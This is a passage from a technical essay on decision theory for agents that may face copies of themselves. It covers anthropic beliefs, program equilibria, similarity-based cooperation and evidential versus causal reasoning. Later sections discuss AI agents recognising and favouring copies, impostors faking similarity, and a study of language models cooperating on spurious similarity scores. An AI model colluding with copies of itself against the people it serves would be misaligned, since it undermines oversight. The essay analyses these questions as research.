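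An agent's beliefs about whether it has a copy can change if it gives less weight to hypotheses that take more bits to specify its location. Suppose an agent weights every pair of programs by $2^{-\text{length}}$, as AIXI weights environments. Reflective AIXI does roughly this if the shortest program for its history consists of a world and a place in it. In the coin example, locating the agent takes no extra bits in the world without a copy and one extra bit in the world with a copy, to specify slot 1 or slot 2. The three possibilities have relative weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the agent gives tails a probability of 1/2, rather than the 2/3 implied by the slot formula.

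The addresses may also differ in length. Among a million copies, slot 1,000,000 has a short description, while slot 738,201 takes about 20 bits to describe. An agent of this kind would give slot 1,000,000 more weight than its neighbours, whereas the slot formula weights all slots equally.

### A bet on whether one has a copy

The disagreement over the coin is familiar to philosophers from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Halfers say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and thirders say 1/3.

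A bet shows when this matters. After the coin toss and any copying, each instance can accept a bet that pays 1.5 if the coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. The instances have the same history, so they all accept or all refuse. The agents here use causal decision theory, so each considers only the effect of its own acceptance.

| | Probability of tails | Value of accepting, if rewards are added | Value of accepting, if rewards are averaged |
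|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 2/3 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| Halfer | 1/2 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Planner before the toss | 1/2 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The planner in the last row chooses for all the instances at once. If rewards add up, the two copies lose 2 between them on tails, so accepting is a mistake. The thirder refuses and the halfer accepts. If the designer cares about the average reward per instance instead, accepting is right, and both of them accept. (On tails, each copy's loss then lowers the average by only 0.5.)

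*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2017) proves a general version of the first result. In games whose payoffs add up over the separate decisions, a thirder who uses causal decision theory always maximises the payoff expected at the start, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. Conitzer doesn't think this necessarily settles which beliefs are correct, because an agent can also choose badly for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. But a designer who wants to add up the rewards of all copies still has a good reason to pair causal decision theory with the slot formula's way of counting.

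### The absent-minded driver

The instances in the coin example exist at the same time, but the same difficulty arises when one agent makes a decision twice and can't remember whether it has already made it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and the driver knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

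The driver gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he never exits, but he can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability $p$ at each intersection, his expected payoff is $4p(1-p) + p^2$, which is highest at $p = 2/3$. The best plan is therefore to exit with probability 1/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

Now he reaches an intersection. He is certain to reach the first one and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so his probability of being at the first is $1/(1+2/3) = 3/5$. This is the slot formula with intersections in place of slots. If he now recalculates the best exit probability for this intersection and any later one, he gets 2/3 instead of the planned 1/3. He wants to change the plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences are the same.

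If he allows himself to revise it in this way, the only plan he won't want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9. That plan has an expected payoff of about 1.19, which is less than the 1.33 he expected from his original plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a solution in which the driver treats his choice at this intersection as separate from that of his "twin-self" at the other one, and assumes that the twin will keep to the plan. Exiting now has an expected value of $\tfrac{2}{5}\times 4 = 1.6$. Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection, where the twin has yet to act, and 1 at the second, for an expected value of $\tfrac{3}{5}\times 2 + \tfrac{2}{5}\times 1 = 1.6$. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan of exiting with probability 1/3.

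This only works with the right beliefs. A halfer would divide the probability of each trip equally among the intersections on it, and so assign a probability of 2/3 to being at the first intersection. Exiting would then be worth about 1.33 and continuing about 1.67, so he would continue at both intersections and end up at the motel.

Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning at the intersection intuitive and endorse neither as universally valid. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations differ between planning and acting, but without paradox or inconsistency. For a learning agent, the second way of reasoning has a clear practical advantage. If an agent uses the slot formula and also assumes that its present choice determines its choice at the other intersection, it counts the connection between the two choices twice and gets a lower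 expected reward.

### Plans that survive their own execution

The driver's plan is a ratifiable policy, meaning that it chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that this is no accident. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, restate the result for any problem in which exact copies make all the decisions. Let $\#(s)$ be the number of times an instance of the agent is in situation $s$. If a causal agent with policy $\pi$ believes that it is in $s$ with probability

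$$P(s \mid \pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\#(s) \mid \pi]}{\sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}[\#(s') \mid \pi]},$$

then every policy that is best from the start is also ratifiable.

The converse is false, because a bad policy may also be ratifiable. Suppose each instance of an agent has a button that gives it a reward of 1 when pressed. If the original agent presses its button, it also loses 3, and nine copies appear with the memories it had just before pressing. The copies' buttons don't create further copies. Each instance cares only about its own reward.

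An agent that expects to press the button assigns a probability of only 1/10 to being the original. Pressing is then worth $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, so it presses. An agent that expects not to press knows it is the original, since there would be no copies without a press. Pressing is then worth −2, so it doesn't press. Both policies are ratifiable, and more computation won't help the agent choose between them. If reflective AIXI faced such a problem, its choice could depend on which reflective oracle it had.

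Uncertainty about which copy it is can also reverse a causal agent's choice in Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that simulates the agent to predict its choice. If the agent assigns probability 1/2 to being the simulation, taking only the opaque box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put \$1,000,000 in it and a 50% chance of costing the real agent \$1,000. One-boxing therefore has an expected advantage of \$499,500, even though the agent still counts only what its action causes.

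The argument works only if a simulated agent values the real agent's money as its own, because if the agent is the simulation, the real agent gets the million. A copy-centred agent of the kind Orseau defines counts only the rewards of its own successors, and a current-slot agent counts only those of its own slot, so neither has an obvious reason to care about the real agent's boxes.

Orseau's framework cannot represent that case directly, because it doesn't let copies affect one another. What happens to an agent can depend only on its own history, its action and the slots involved. After a split, the two copies never compete for a machine, divide a job between them or play the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Orseau imposed this restriction because interaction between universal agents was an open problem in 2014. A year later, reflective oracles gave such agents a way to have accurate hypotheses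 about one another. Without interaction, an agent in one slot receives no evidence about the program in another and has no reason to consider whether it is a copy.

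## How an agent can tell that another agent is its copy

Agents that trade, negotiate or share a machine receive evidence about one another's programs. The best evidence is the other agent's source code. An agent without the source code might get a trustworthy measure of how similar the two agents are. If it has neither, it has to rely on the other agent's behaviour and its own prior.

### Reading the other agent's source code

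In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players submit programs that read each other's source code before acting. In a program equilibrium, neither player would gain by submitting a different program. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of IsMeBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used here, two IsMeBots get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against IsMeBot gets at most 1, because IsMeBot defects.

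IsMeBot never wrongly identifies a different program as its copy, because identical code guarantees an identical policy. But it fails to recognise nearly every program that behaves the same way with different code. If one player adds a comment, which has no effect when the program runs, the two texts differ and both programs defect. The same happens if two programmers write the same program with different variable names, and each gets a payoff of 1.

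No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether the two behave alike, so later designs have the agent check only whether its opponent will cooperate.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that use proofs to decide whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate rather than getting stuck waiting for each other, even if their code differs. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by the theorem it can prove P, and both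 FairBots cooperate. Critch showed that the argument still holds when each program stops after a fixed but large enough amount of searching.

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain is 20 levels long on average. The chain ends in cooperation and every level copies it, so both programs always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that simulation-based and proof-based programs also cooperate with each other, although their code has little in common.

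Strictly speaking, neither FairBot nor the simulating program recognises copies, since both also cooperate with a program that cooperates with everybody, which is not a copy of either. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. They count IsMeBot and a program that cooperates if its own cooperation implies the opponent's as similarity-based, but not FairBot.

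Whether the opponent is a copy or just a program that provably cooperates matters little to a player who only wants cooperation in this game. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) works out the equilibria among twelve programs. DupocBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Like FairBot, it defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. But recognising a copy also lets an agent predict what the copy will do in other games, which a proof of cooperation in this game does not.

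### A number for how different two policies are

Agents will rarely be able to read each other's code. Size is also a problem for neural networks, since at least one of the two would have to take in as many parameters as it has itself. Oesterheld and colleagues instead give each agent a single noisy number that measures how much the two policies differ. A mediator could supply this number, or the agents might be able to see that they came from the same code base.

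In the simplest case, two designers each choose a threshold for their agent. Each agent sees the difference between the thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each agent and uniform between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is no higher than its own threshold. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, each agent sees 0.25 plus noise, so they cooperate with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate.

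Suppose the payoffs are the usual ones, except that a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. Each defection then raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the opponent's by 3. If one designer lowers her threshold from 1 to 0.9, both agents see 0.1 plus noise. Her agent now defects with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.1. She gains 0.2 from her own agent's defections and loses 0.3 from the other's, so she is better off leaving the threshold at 1. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1 form an equilibrium in this game. The only other equilibria have both thresholds at or below 0, so both agents always defect.

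The amount of cooperation depends on the payoffs and the noise. If a lone defector gets 5, lowering the threshold to 0.9 raises the designer's expected payoff from 3 to 3.08. Equal thresholds then form an equilibrium only if they are at most 2/3. With bell-shaped noise and payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the thresholds cannot exceed the most likely value of the noise, so even exact copies cooperate at most half the time.

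The possible equilibria also depend on how the difference between policies is measured. Any outcome that gives both players more than they could secure against a hostile opponent is an equilibrium under some measure. One perverse measure treats a policy as closer to a particular different policy than to its own copy, which makes it an equilibrium for one player to always cooperate while the other defects a third of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues rule out such results by requiring, among other conditions, that copies get the lowest difference scores. Under these conditions, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff in symmetric games where each player's action adds a separate amount to the payoffs.

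None of this requires evidential decision theory. The designers choose the policies before anyone measures the difference, so a designer's choice causes the number that the other agent sees.

### Training networks to use the number

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn such policies. In their game, each of two networks outputs a function, and its payoff depends on how close both outputs are to one function representing cooperation and another representing defection. Mutual cooperation gives each network −1 and mutual defection gives each −5. They trained the networks in turn, adjusting each one's weights to raise its payoff against the other.

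None of the 26 runs that began with random networks ended in cooperation. If the opponent ignores similarity, a network gains nothing by considering it and does best to defect. The researchers therefore pretrained each network to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. Each network learned to cooperate when the number was low and to move towards defection as the number rose. After this pretraining, 26 of 28 runs ended in a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff across all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly closer to mutual cooperation than to mutual defection.

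The pretrained networks cooperated almost fully at first but quickly became less cooperative when they began adjusting to each other. Pretraining taught them to distinguish copies from random networks, which is probably easier than distinguishing copies from skilled opponents that defect. The experimenters computed the similarity score for the networks, so they did not have to judge similarity themselves.

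### Functional similarity as mutual information

An agent that has neither source code nor a trustworthy number can still have beliefs about how its own policy relates to the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues measure this relation within a universe $\lambda$ with policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$. The degree of functional similarity is

$$S(\lambda) = \log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

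Here $w(\lambda)$ is the prior weight of the combination, $w(\pi)$ is the total weight of all universes with that policy, and $w(\nu)$ is the total weight of all universes with that environment. The average of $S$ over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, which is the average number of bits the agent learns about one by finding out the other.

Suppose an agent and another machine can each be a cooperator or a defector. The agent gives a weight of 0.4 to each of the two universes in which they match and 0.1 to each of the two in which they differ, so every policy and every environment has a total weight of 0.5. A matching universe scores $\log_2(0.4/0.25)$, or 0.68 bits, and a mismatched one scores −1.32 bits, for a weighted average of 0.28 bits. If all four universes had a weight of 0.25, every score would be zero, and the agent could not use its own actions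 to learn about the other machine.

The name "functional similarity" is slightly misleading because the formula measures any kind of dependence, as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent assigned probability 0.4 to each mismatched universe and 0.1 to each matching one, the average would still be 0.28 bits, although the agent would now expect the other machine to be its opposite. Whether the agent expects others to resemble it depends on its prior.

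### Why a simplicity prior favours copies

A universe that uses one program twice has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs of the same length. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the world's rules, 50 bits to describe the agent's program, and 10 bits to say "use that program, or this part of it, here as well". Describing the universe with two copies then takes 160 bits, while describing the one with two unrelated programs takes 200.

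| Program in the other machine | Bits to describe that program | Bits for the universe | Weight, compared with writing the same program out in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written out in full | 50 | 200 | 1 |
| Shares a 30-bit planner with the agent | 10 + 20 | 180 | About 1 million |
| Exact copy of the agent | 10 | 160 | About 1 trillion |

Sharing the planner saves 20 bits, which multiplies the weight by $2^{20}$. Meulemans and colleagues roughly approximate the degree of functional similarity by the number of bits saved, which is 20 for the shared planner and 40 for the copy.

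The table compares two descriptions of one program, but the other machine might run any of an enormous number of programs. If these together have a weight close to 1, the copy, with its 10-bit description, has a prior probability of about 1 in 1,000. The agent should therefore not conclude that the other machine is almost certainly a copy.

An agent can gather evidence that another machine is its copy by watching it make a series of two-way choices and comparing them with what it would have done itself. If a stranger would match the agent half the time, each match doubles the odds that the machine is a copy. If the odds start at about 1 to 1,000, ten matches make them about even, and twenty raise them to about 1,000 to 1. An agent whose beliefs about itself and its environment were independent would need 50 matches to reach even odds, because it would have to identify the other machine's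 50-bit program from its choices alone. A match is much weaker evidence when most strangers would make the same choice. If 99% of them would, it raises the odds by only about 1%.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that a simplicity prior never treats policy and environment as independent, whichever universal computer defines program length, as long as there are at least two actions and two percepts. The average functional similarity is therefore always positive, and the similarity for particular pairs of policy and environment can be arbitrarily large. The proof uses a policy and an environment whose programs are both very long and nearly identical. The program for a universe that contains both is barely longer than the program for one that contains either, so it is shorter than the two separate programs combined by almost the length of an entire program.

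A similar theorem covers programs that share only some subroutines. It requires that an observer be able to infer what the shared subroutines do from the behaviour of the whole program. A planner that both programs contain but never use would not meet this condition, and knowing about it would not help either agent predict the other.

Even when the average score is positive, some universes can have negative scores. In those universes, the agent may learn more slowly than it would with independent beliefs, but its predictions are at least as good when averaged over the prior.

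### Same weights, same prompt, same history, same behaviour

People call two AI systems "the same" for several reasons, some more useful for prediction than others. For example, when one language model plays both the buyer and the seller in a negotiation, the two instances have the same weights but different prompts. To predict what the seller will do, the buyer has to know or guess the seller's prompt, because the buyer's own next move may be a poor guide.

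Two models from rival companies may have the same prompt but different weights, so they may handle the same task differently. Two instances with the same weights and prompt may still have different histories, perhaps because only one of them has read a certain email. If their histories and the software that runs them also match, only random sampling can make them behave differently.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) count two language-model agents as exact copies only if they share the same base model, prompt, software that organises their work, and quantisation (the rounding of weights to save memory). They consider encounters between exact copies rare in practice.

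An agent can predict another agent's next action if it knows that both would act the same way in the other's current situation. Shared weights guarantee this for every possible input, whereas observed behaviour supports the prediction only to the extent that the new situation resembles those already observed. A fine-tuned version of a model is an intermediate case, because it shares most of its training with the original but may differ in the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to change.

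### Agents that imitate similarity

If agents treat their copies better than strangers, a stranger can gain by passing for a copy. Biologists know this problem from the green beard effect, in which a hypothetical gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. The gene can spread as long as nobody who lacks it can grow the beard.

For software, the equivalent of a green beard could be a tag such as a declared model name. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if players can choose their tags independently of their policies, they defect in every Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, because a defector can use any tag. In simulations of evolving populations, cooperation among agents with the same tag can flourish for a while. Then defectors with that tag take over, and cooperation may start again among agents with a different tag.

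The number that measures how much two policies differ is harder to fake, because an agent can lower it only by becoming more similar in the respects it measures. Matching source code is harder still to fake, since any program that passes IsMeBot's test is a copy. However, the agent also needs some assurance that its opponent is running the code it showed.

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to fake. Suppose an impostor runs the agent's program for twenty rounds and then defects. If the switch adds 12 bits to its description, a prior based on description length makes the impostor 4,096 times less probable than a true copy. The first twenty rounds can't change that ratio, because both programs behave identically in them. The low prior is reasonable if nobody has a motive to build impostors. If building them is profitable, they may be far more common than their description length suggests, and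 the agent would do better to ask who built the other machine and why.

An agent may also accept evidence that has nothing to do with similarity. Kundu and colleagues gave five language models a score for how similar they were to an opponent and, in some trials, told them the score came from coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. When the models judged similarity for themselves, they tended to rate one another as highly similar, even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. Their ratings fell when they saw the other model's answers without its reasoning, so they had probably given too much weight to a familiar style of explanation.

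## Treating one's own choice as evidence about a copy

An agent can use source code, similarity scores and past behaviour to estimate the probability that the other player is its copy. An evidential agent cooperates if that probability is high enough, while a causal agent defects regardless.

### How sure an evidential agent has to be

Let $q$ be the probability that the other player is a copy that will choose as the agent does, and let $c$ be the probability that a stranger would cooperate. With the usual payoffs, an evidential agent values cooperating at $3q + 3c(1-q)$ and defecting at $q + (1+4c)(1-q)$. It therefore cooperates when

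$$2q > (1-q)(1+c), \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{1+c}{3+c}.$$

An agent that cooperates with a copy gets 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2. If it cooperates with a stranger, it loses 1 when the stranger defects and 2 when the stranger cooperates, so its average loss is $1+c$, where $c$ is the probability that the stranger cooperates.

| Chance that a stranger cooperates | Probability of a copy needed for cooperation |
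|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.33 |
| 0.5 | above 0.43 |
| 1 | above 0.50 |

The threshold is higher when a stranger is more likely to cooperate, because the agent gains more by defecting against it. The middle row agrees with the earlier result that the other player must match the agent's action with a probability above 5/7. A copy always matches and the stranger in that row matches half the time, so a 3/7 chance of a copy gives a 5/7 chance of a match. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting against a stranger gains 1 whatever the stranger does, so the threshold is 1/2 however often the stranger cooperates.

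A causal agent defects at every $q$, including $q = 1$, when it is sure that it faces a copy. As before, defecting is worth $1+p$ more to it than cooperating, where $p$ is the overall probability that the other player cooperates. When the agent facing a copy notices that it is about to defect, $p$ may fall from close to 1 towards 0, but this only shrinks the advantage of defecting from nearly 2 towards 1.

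### Choices that follow one another

A learning agent acts many times, so it needs a rule for which of its actions count as evidence. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that all plan with the recursion

$$V(h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{e_t} P(e_t)\,\bigl[u(e_t) + V(h_{<t}a_te_t)\bigr]$$

up to the end of a fixed lifetime $m$. They differ in the weight they put on each hidden state $s$ when they work out $P(e_t)$. Here $\mu$ is the agent's model of the world, and $\pi_{t:m}$ is its policy from now until the end.

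| Agent | Weight on hidden state $s$ |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | $\mu(s \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$ |
| Policy-evidential | $\mu(s \mid h_{<t}, \pi_{t:m})$ |
| Causal | $\mu(s \mid h_{<t})$ |

The history $h_{<t}$ contains the agent's past actions, so even the causal agent learns from them. It ignores only the evidence that the action it is now considering would provide.

The two evidential agents differ in when they treat a planned action as evidence. Suppose a parasite makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. An agent that may later meet a kitten can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, because petting it is evidence of infection. The policy-evidential agent counts this planned refusal as evidence immediately, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't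 use the refusal as evidence until it meets a kitten, so it pays the doctor. Causal agents don't differ in this way, because future actions cannot cause earlier percepts.

Evidential agents may also avoid free information. In Newcomb's problem, they would refuse to look inside the opaque box before choosing, because they would take both boxes once they knew its contents, and the predictor would foresee this. Similarly, an evidential agent that has seen its copy's move should defect, since its own choice is no longer evidence about that move.

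A causal agent would pay \$300,000 for a contract that fines it \$2,000 for taking both boxes, if it can sign before the prediction. Similarly, a causal agent that expects someone to copy it tomorrow has a reason to bind itself to cooperate today, because the binding would cause both copies to cooperate.

### Best responses for agents that model themselves

Meulemans and colleagues use the action-evidential rule for their embedded agents. An embedded best response is a policy with the highest expected reward when the agent predicts each percept with $\rho(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$, where $\rho$ is its mixture over universes. They chose this rule partly because it allows copies to cooperate. It also suits language models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent causal interventions.

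They show how two copies can discover that they are copies while playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both agents are deterministic, have the same prior and care only about the current round, so neither cooperates in the hope of a later reward. Suppose each gives a prior weight of 1/4 to "the other player has my policy" and 3/4 to "the other player's policy is an independent draw". A policy drawn in this way always defects with probability 1/5, and otherwise its moves are as unpredictable as coin tosses. Each agent is equally unsure of its own policy. With the usual payoffs, play goes as follows:

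| Round | Probability of a copy | Chance that a stranger cooperates | Threshold | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.41 | defect |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.40 | defect |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.38 | cooperate |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.43 | cooperate |

Each round in which the agents' moves match raises the probability they assign to facing a copy, and from round 3 onward they always cooperate. If they had started with a probability of 1/11 or less, they would have defected forever, because a stranger that always defects would explain the same history well enough.

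Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the play that actually occurs. In the approximate version, the predictions only have to be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.

If both copies always cooperate, they never observe what would follow a defection. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes as the limit of beliefs that give every action some positive probability. Suppose the agent expects joint cooperation with probability $1-\delta$ and joint defection with probability $\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the agent still believes that its copy would defect if the agent did, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is a best response. If the agent instead assigns probability $\delta$ to defecting alone,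 defecting is worth 5 and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, even though in the limit both sets of beliefs predict that the copies always cooperate.

An embedded equilibrium settles such questions with a distribution, known to all the players, that describes how their policies depend on one another. The policies might be related because the players are kin, or because a designer runs the same program on both sides. If the distribution ties the copies' policies together, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium of the one-shot game. If it holds the other players' policies fixed, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but not every subjective equilibrium is embedded.

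The convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which players see every past move and know their own payoffs. It assumes that each player follows an embedded best response, and that each player's mixture has a grain of truth and gives every action some probability. Then for any $\varepsilon$, there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the players are in an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also all have the same mixture, as copies do, their play comes within $\varepsilon$ of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

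The theorem doesn't favour cooperation, since in the example the prior weight on facing a copy determines whether the agents always cooperate or always defect. The guarantee is weaker when agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their payoffs, because each agent's private history acts as a signal that the others lack. In this setting, the subjective embedded equilibrium also coincides with the ordinary subjective equilibrium. An agent that leaves itself out of its hypotheses can still come to cooperate if, like AIXI, it believes that its move affects its copy's move.

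### An agent that has to trust itself

Wyeth studies an agent that also uses the action-evidential rule but looks only one step ahead. It forecasts its later actions instead of assuming it will choose them well. It has a single distribution over actions and percepts, and its hypotheses are programs that can query a reflective oracle. Its own policy is one of these programs, so it avoids joint AIXI's learning problem. It can also learn that radiation makes its commands go wrong in certain rooms, without the special treatment that hardened AIXI needs.

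An agent that forecasts its own actions can doubt that it will follow through, and the same self-doubt could keep Self-AIXI from starting its two-day job. Wyeth's example is an excellent swimmer who wants to reach another island but could also choose to sink after jumping in. If reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.8 and drowning is worth 0, the swimmer jumps only if it is more than 80% sure that it will swim. An agent that planned the whole trip would jump, but it would also assume that it stays in control in the radioactive room.

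Wyeth therefore assumes self-trust, meaning that the agent gives weight at least $1-\delta$ to the hypothesis that it will keep choosing by the same rule in the true environment. He offered a proof that, in a deterministic environment, such an agent is nearly optimal if $\delta$ is small enough. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. A specially chosen oracle might repair the proof, but he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

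Wyeth expects learning from its own actions to affect how the agent plays against copies of itself, but he has not studied such games. He suggests giving the copies a "cooperative" oracle, since the oracle determines which equilibrium they play.

### The dominance argument

Defenders of causal decision theory hold that an action under the agent's direct control should not change the agent's beliefs about things the action doesn't cause. The action doesn't cause the copy's move, and defecting earns a higher reward whatever that move is. A friend who could see the copy's move and wanted the agent to earn the highest possible reward would recommend defecting in either case. An evidential agent cooperates even if it knows this.

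An evidential agent would reply that the copy runs the same program, so both get 1 if the program follows the friend's advice to defect, and both get 3 if it ignores the advice. A causal agent can accept this, and agree that it would do better with a program that cooperates, but still defect. It regards the copy's move as already fixed, so defecting adds 1 or 2 to its own payoff.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends the causal side with realistic cases. The predictors in these cases use ordinary statistical patterns and are accurate enough for an evidential agent to take one box, but Neal argues that taking both is clearly rational. He also recommends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, setting aside the motives that most people have. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor because he thinks it would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, in which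 case the earlier causal argument for taking one box applies.

Neal's ordinary cases involve people, whose background predicts their choices only loosely. A person can reconsider after the prediction and reach a different conclusion, whereas a deterministic copy with the same history reconsiders in exactly the same way. His examples are therefore more persuasive about two similar strangers than about two exact copies. His exception doesn't help the copies cooperate either, because an agent that counts only its own reward still gains by defecting, even if it can't tell which of the two players it is.

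Everitt and colleagues raise a difficulty for causal decision theory. A modeller can remove the uncertainty about the hidden state and treat the copy's move as a chance outcome of the agent's action, without changing the probability of any history. The evidential agents' choices stay the same, but the causal agent now cooperates. Defenders of causal decision theory can correctly object that the second model misdescribes the causes, but an agent that learns only from its history has no data to distinguish the two models.

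### Actions as interventions

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, rejects the evidential rule for past actions as well. His hypotheses generate both actions and observations, like universes, but only the observations change their weights:

$$w(p \mid h_{\le t}) \propto w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(o_k \mid h_{<k}, a_k).$$

Here $p$ labels a hypothesis and $\nu_p$ gives its forecasts. Recording another action leaves every weight as it was.

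The earlier example with two equally weighted universes, where the agent and another machine each cooperate with probability 0.9 or 0.3, shows how the rules differ. Suppose the agent cooperated yesterday and has not seen what the other machine did. Today it estimates the chance that the other machine will cooperate:

| Rule | If the agent cooperates today | If the agent defects today |
|---|---|---|
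| Action-evidential | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Causal, as Everitt and colleagues define it | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ortega's | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Even the action-evidential agent should defect here. Cooperating is worth 2.52 and defecting 2.92, because the connection between the two machines is too weak.

Ortega's argument concerns hypotheses that predict the same responses from the world but different actions by the agent. His agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the weights and takes the action it prescribes, rather than maximising reward. Suppose one hypothesis is "always go left", another is "always go right", and the agent draws the first. If the agent treated going left as evidence, it would become certain of the first hypothesis because of a random draw.

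This is a good reason not to update in that case, but hypotheses about copies are different because they describe the world differently. If the other machine runs the agent's program, the agent's action is evidence about what that machine will do. Updating on that action is sound when the agent has a grain of truth, but otherwise Ortega's rule is safer. His agent can still learn from the other machine's observed moves and may eventually discover that they match its own, though it can't do this in a one-shot game.

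### Common causes

Smoking and cancer could be correlated even if smoking were harmless, provided that some gene caused both. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats this as ordinary confounding, in which a common cause distorts a comparison. In this framework, the evidential rule compares the people who already take each action, while the causal rule compares what would happen if an outside intervention made everyone take it. If smoking were harmless, anyone who quit because of the evidential comparison alone would lose the pleasure of smoking without lowering their risk of cancer.

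A numerical version of the kitten example shows the mistake. Suppose half of all people have the parasite, 80% of infected people and 20% of healthy people feel an urge to pet kittens, and people with the urge give in to it. Petting has a value of 1 and infection has a value of −10. If the agent pets the kitten, the agent's chance of being infected is 80%, so the expected value of petting is −7. If it refuses, the chance is 20% and the expected value is −2. The evidential agent therefore refuses, even though petting cannot infect it.

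A long-standing reply, the tickle defence, is that a self-aware agent would notice its urge to pet the kitten before choosing. Once it has noticed the urge, its chance of infection is 80% whatever it does. Petting is then worth −7 and refusing −8, so it pets the kitten. The reply works only if the parasite influences the choice through something the agent can notice.

Copies also have a common cause, their shared program, and Meulemans and colleagues base their account of functional similarity on common causes. But the program influences each copy's choice through all of that copy's reasoning. Unlike in the parasite case, no earlier sign gives the agent all the information about its copy that its own decision will. Agents that are only partly similar are harder to classify. For example, two language models trained on the same text may share a habit of cooperating. If an agent already knows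 about the habit, following it reveals nothing new about the other model, but the conclusion it reaches in an unfamiliar case might.

### An agent that already knows what it will do

All these calculations compare actions that the agent might take. Demski and Garrabrant show how this comparison can fail using the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the \$5, the probability of any outcome given that it takes the \$10 is 0/0, which is undefined. An ideal Bayesian agent that knows its source code has this problem, because it knows everything that follows from the code, including its own action.

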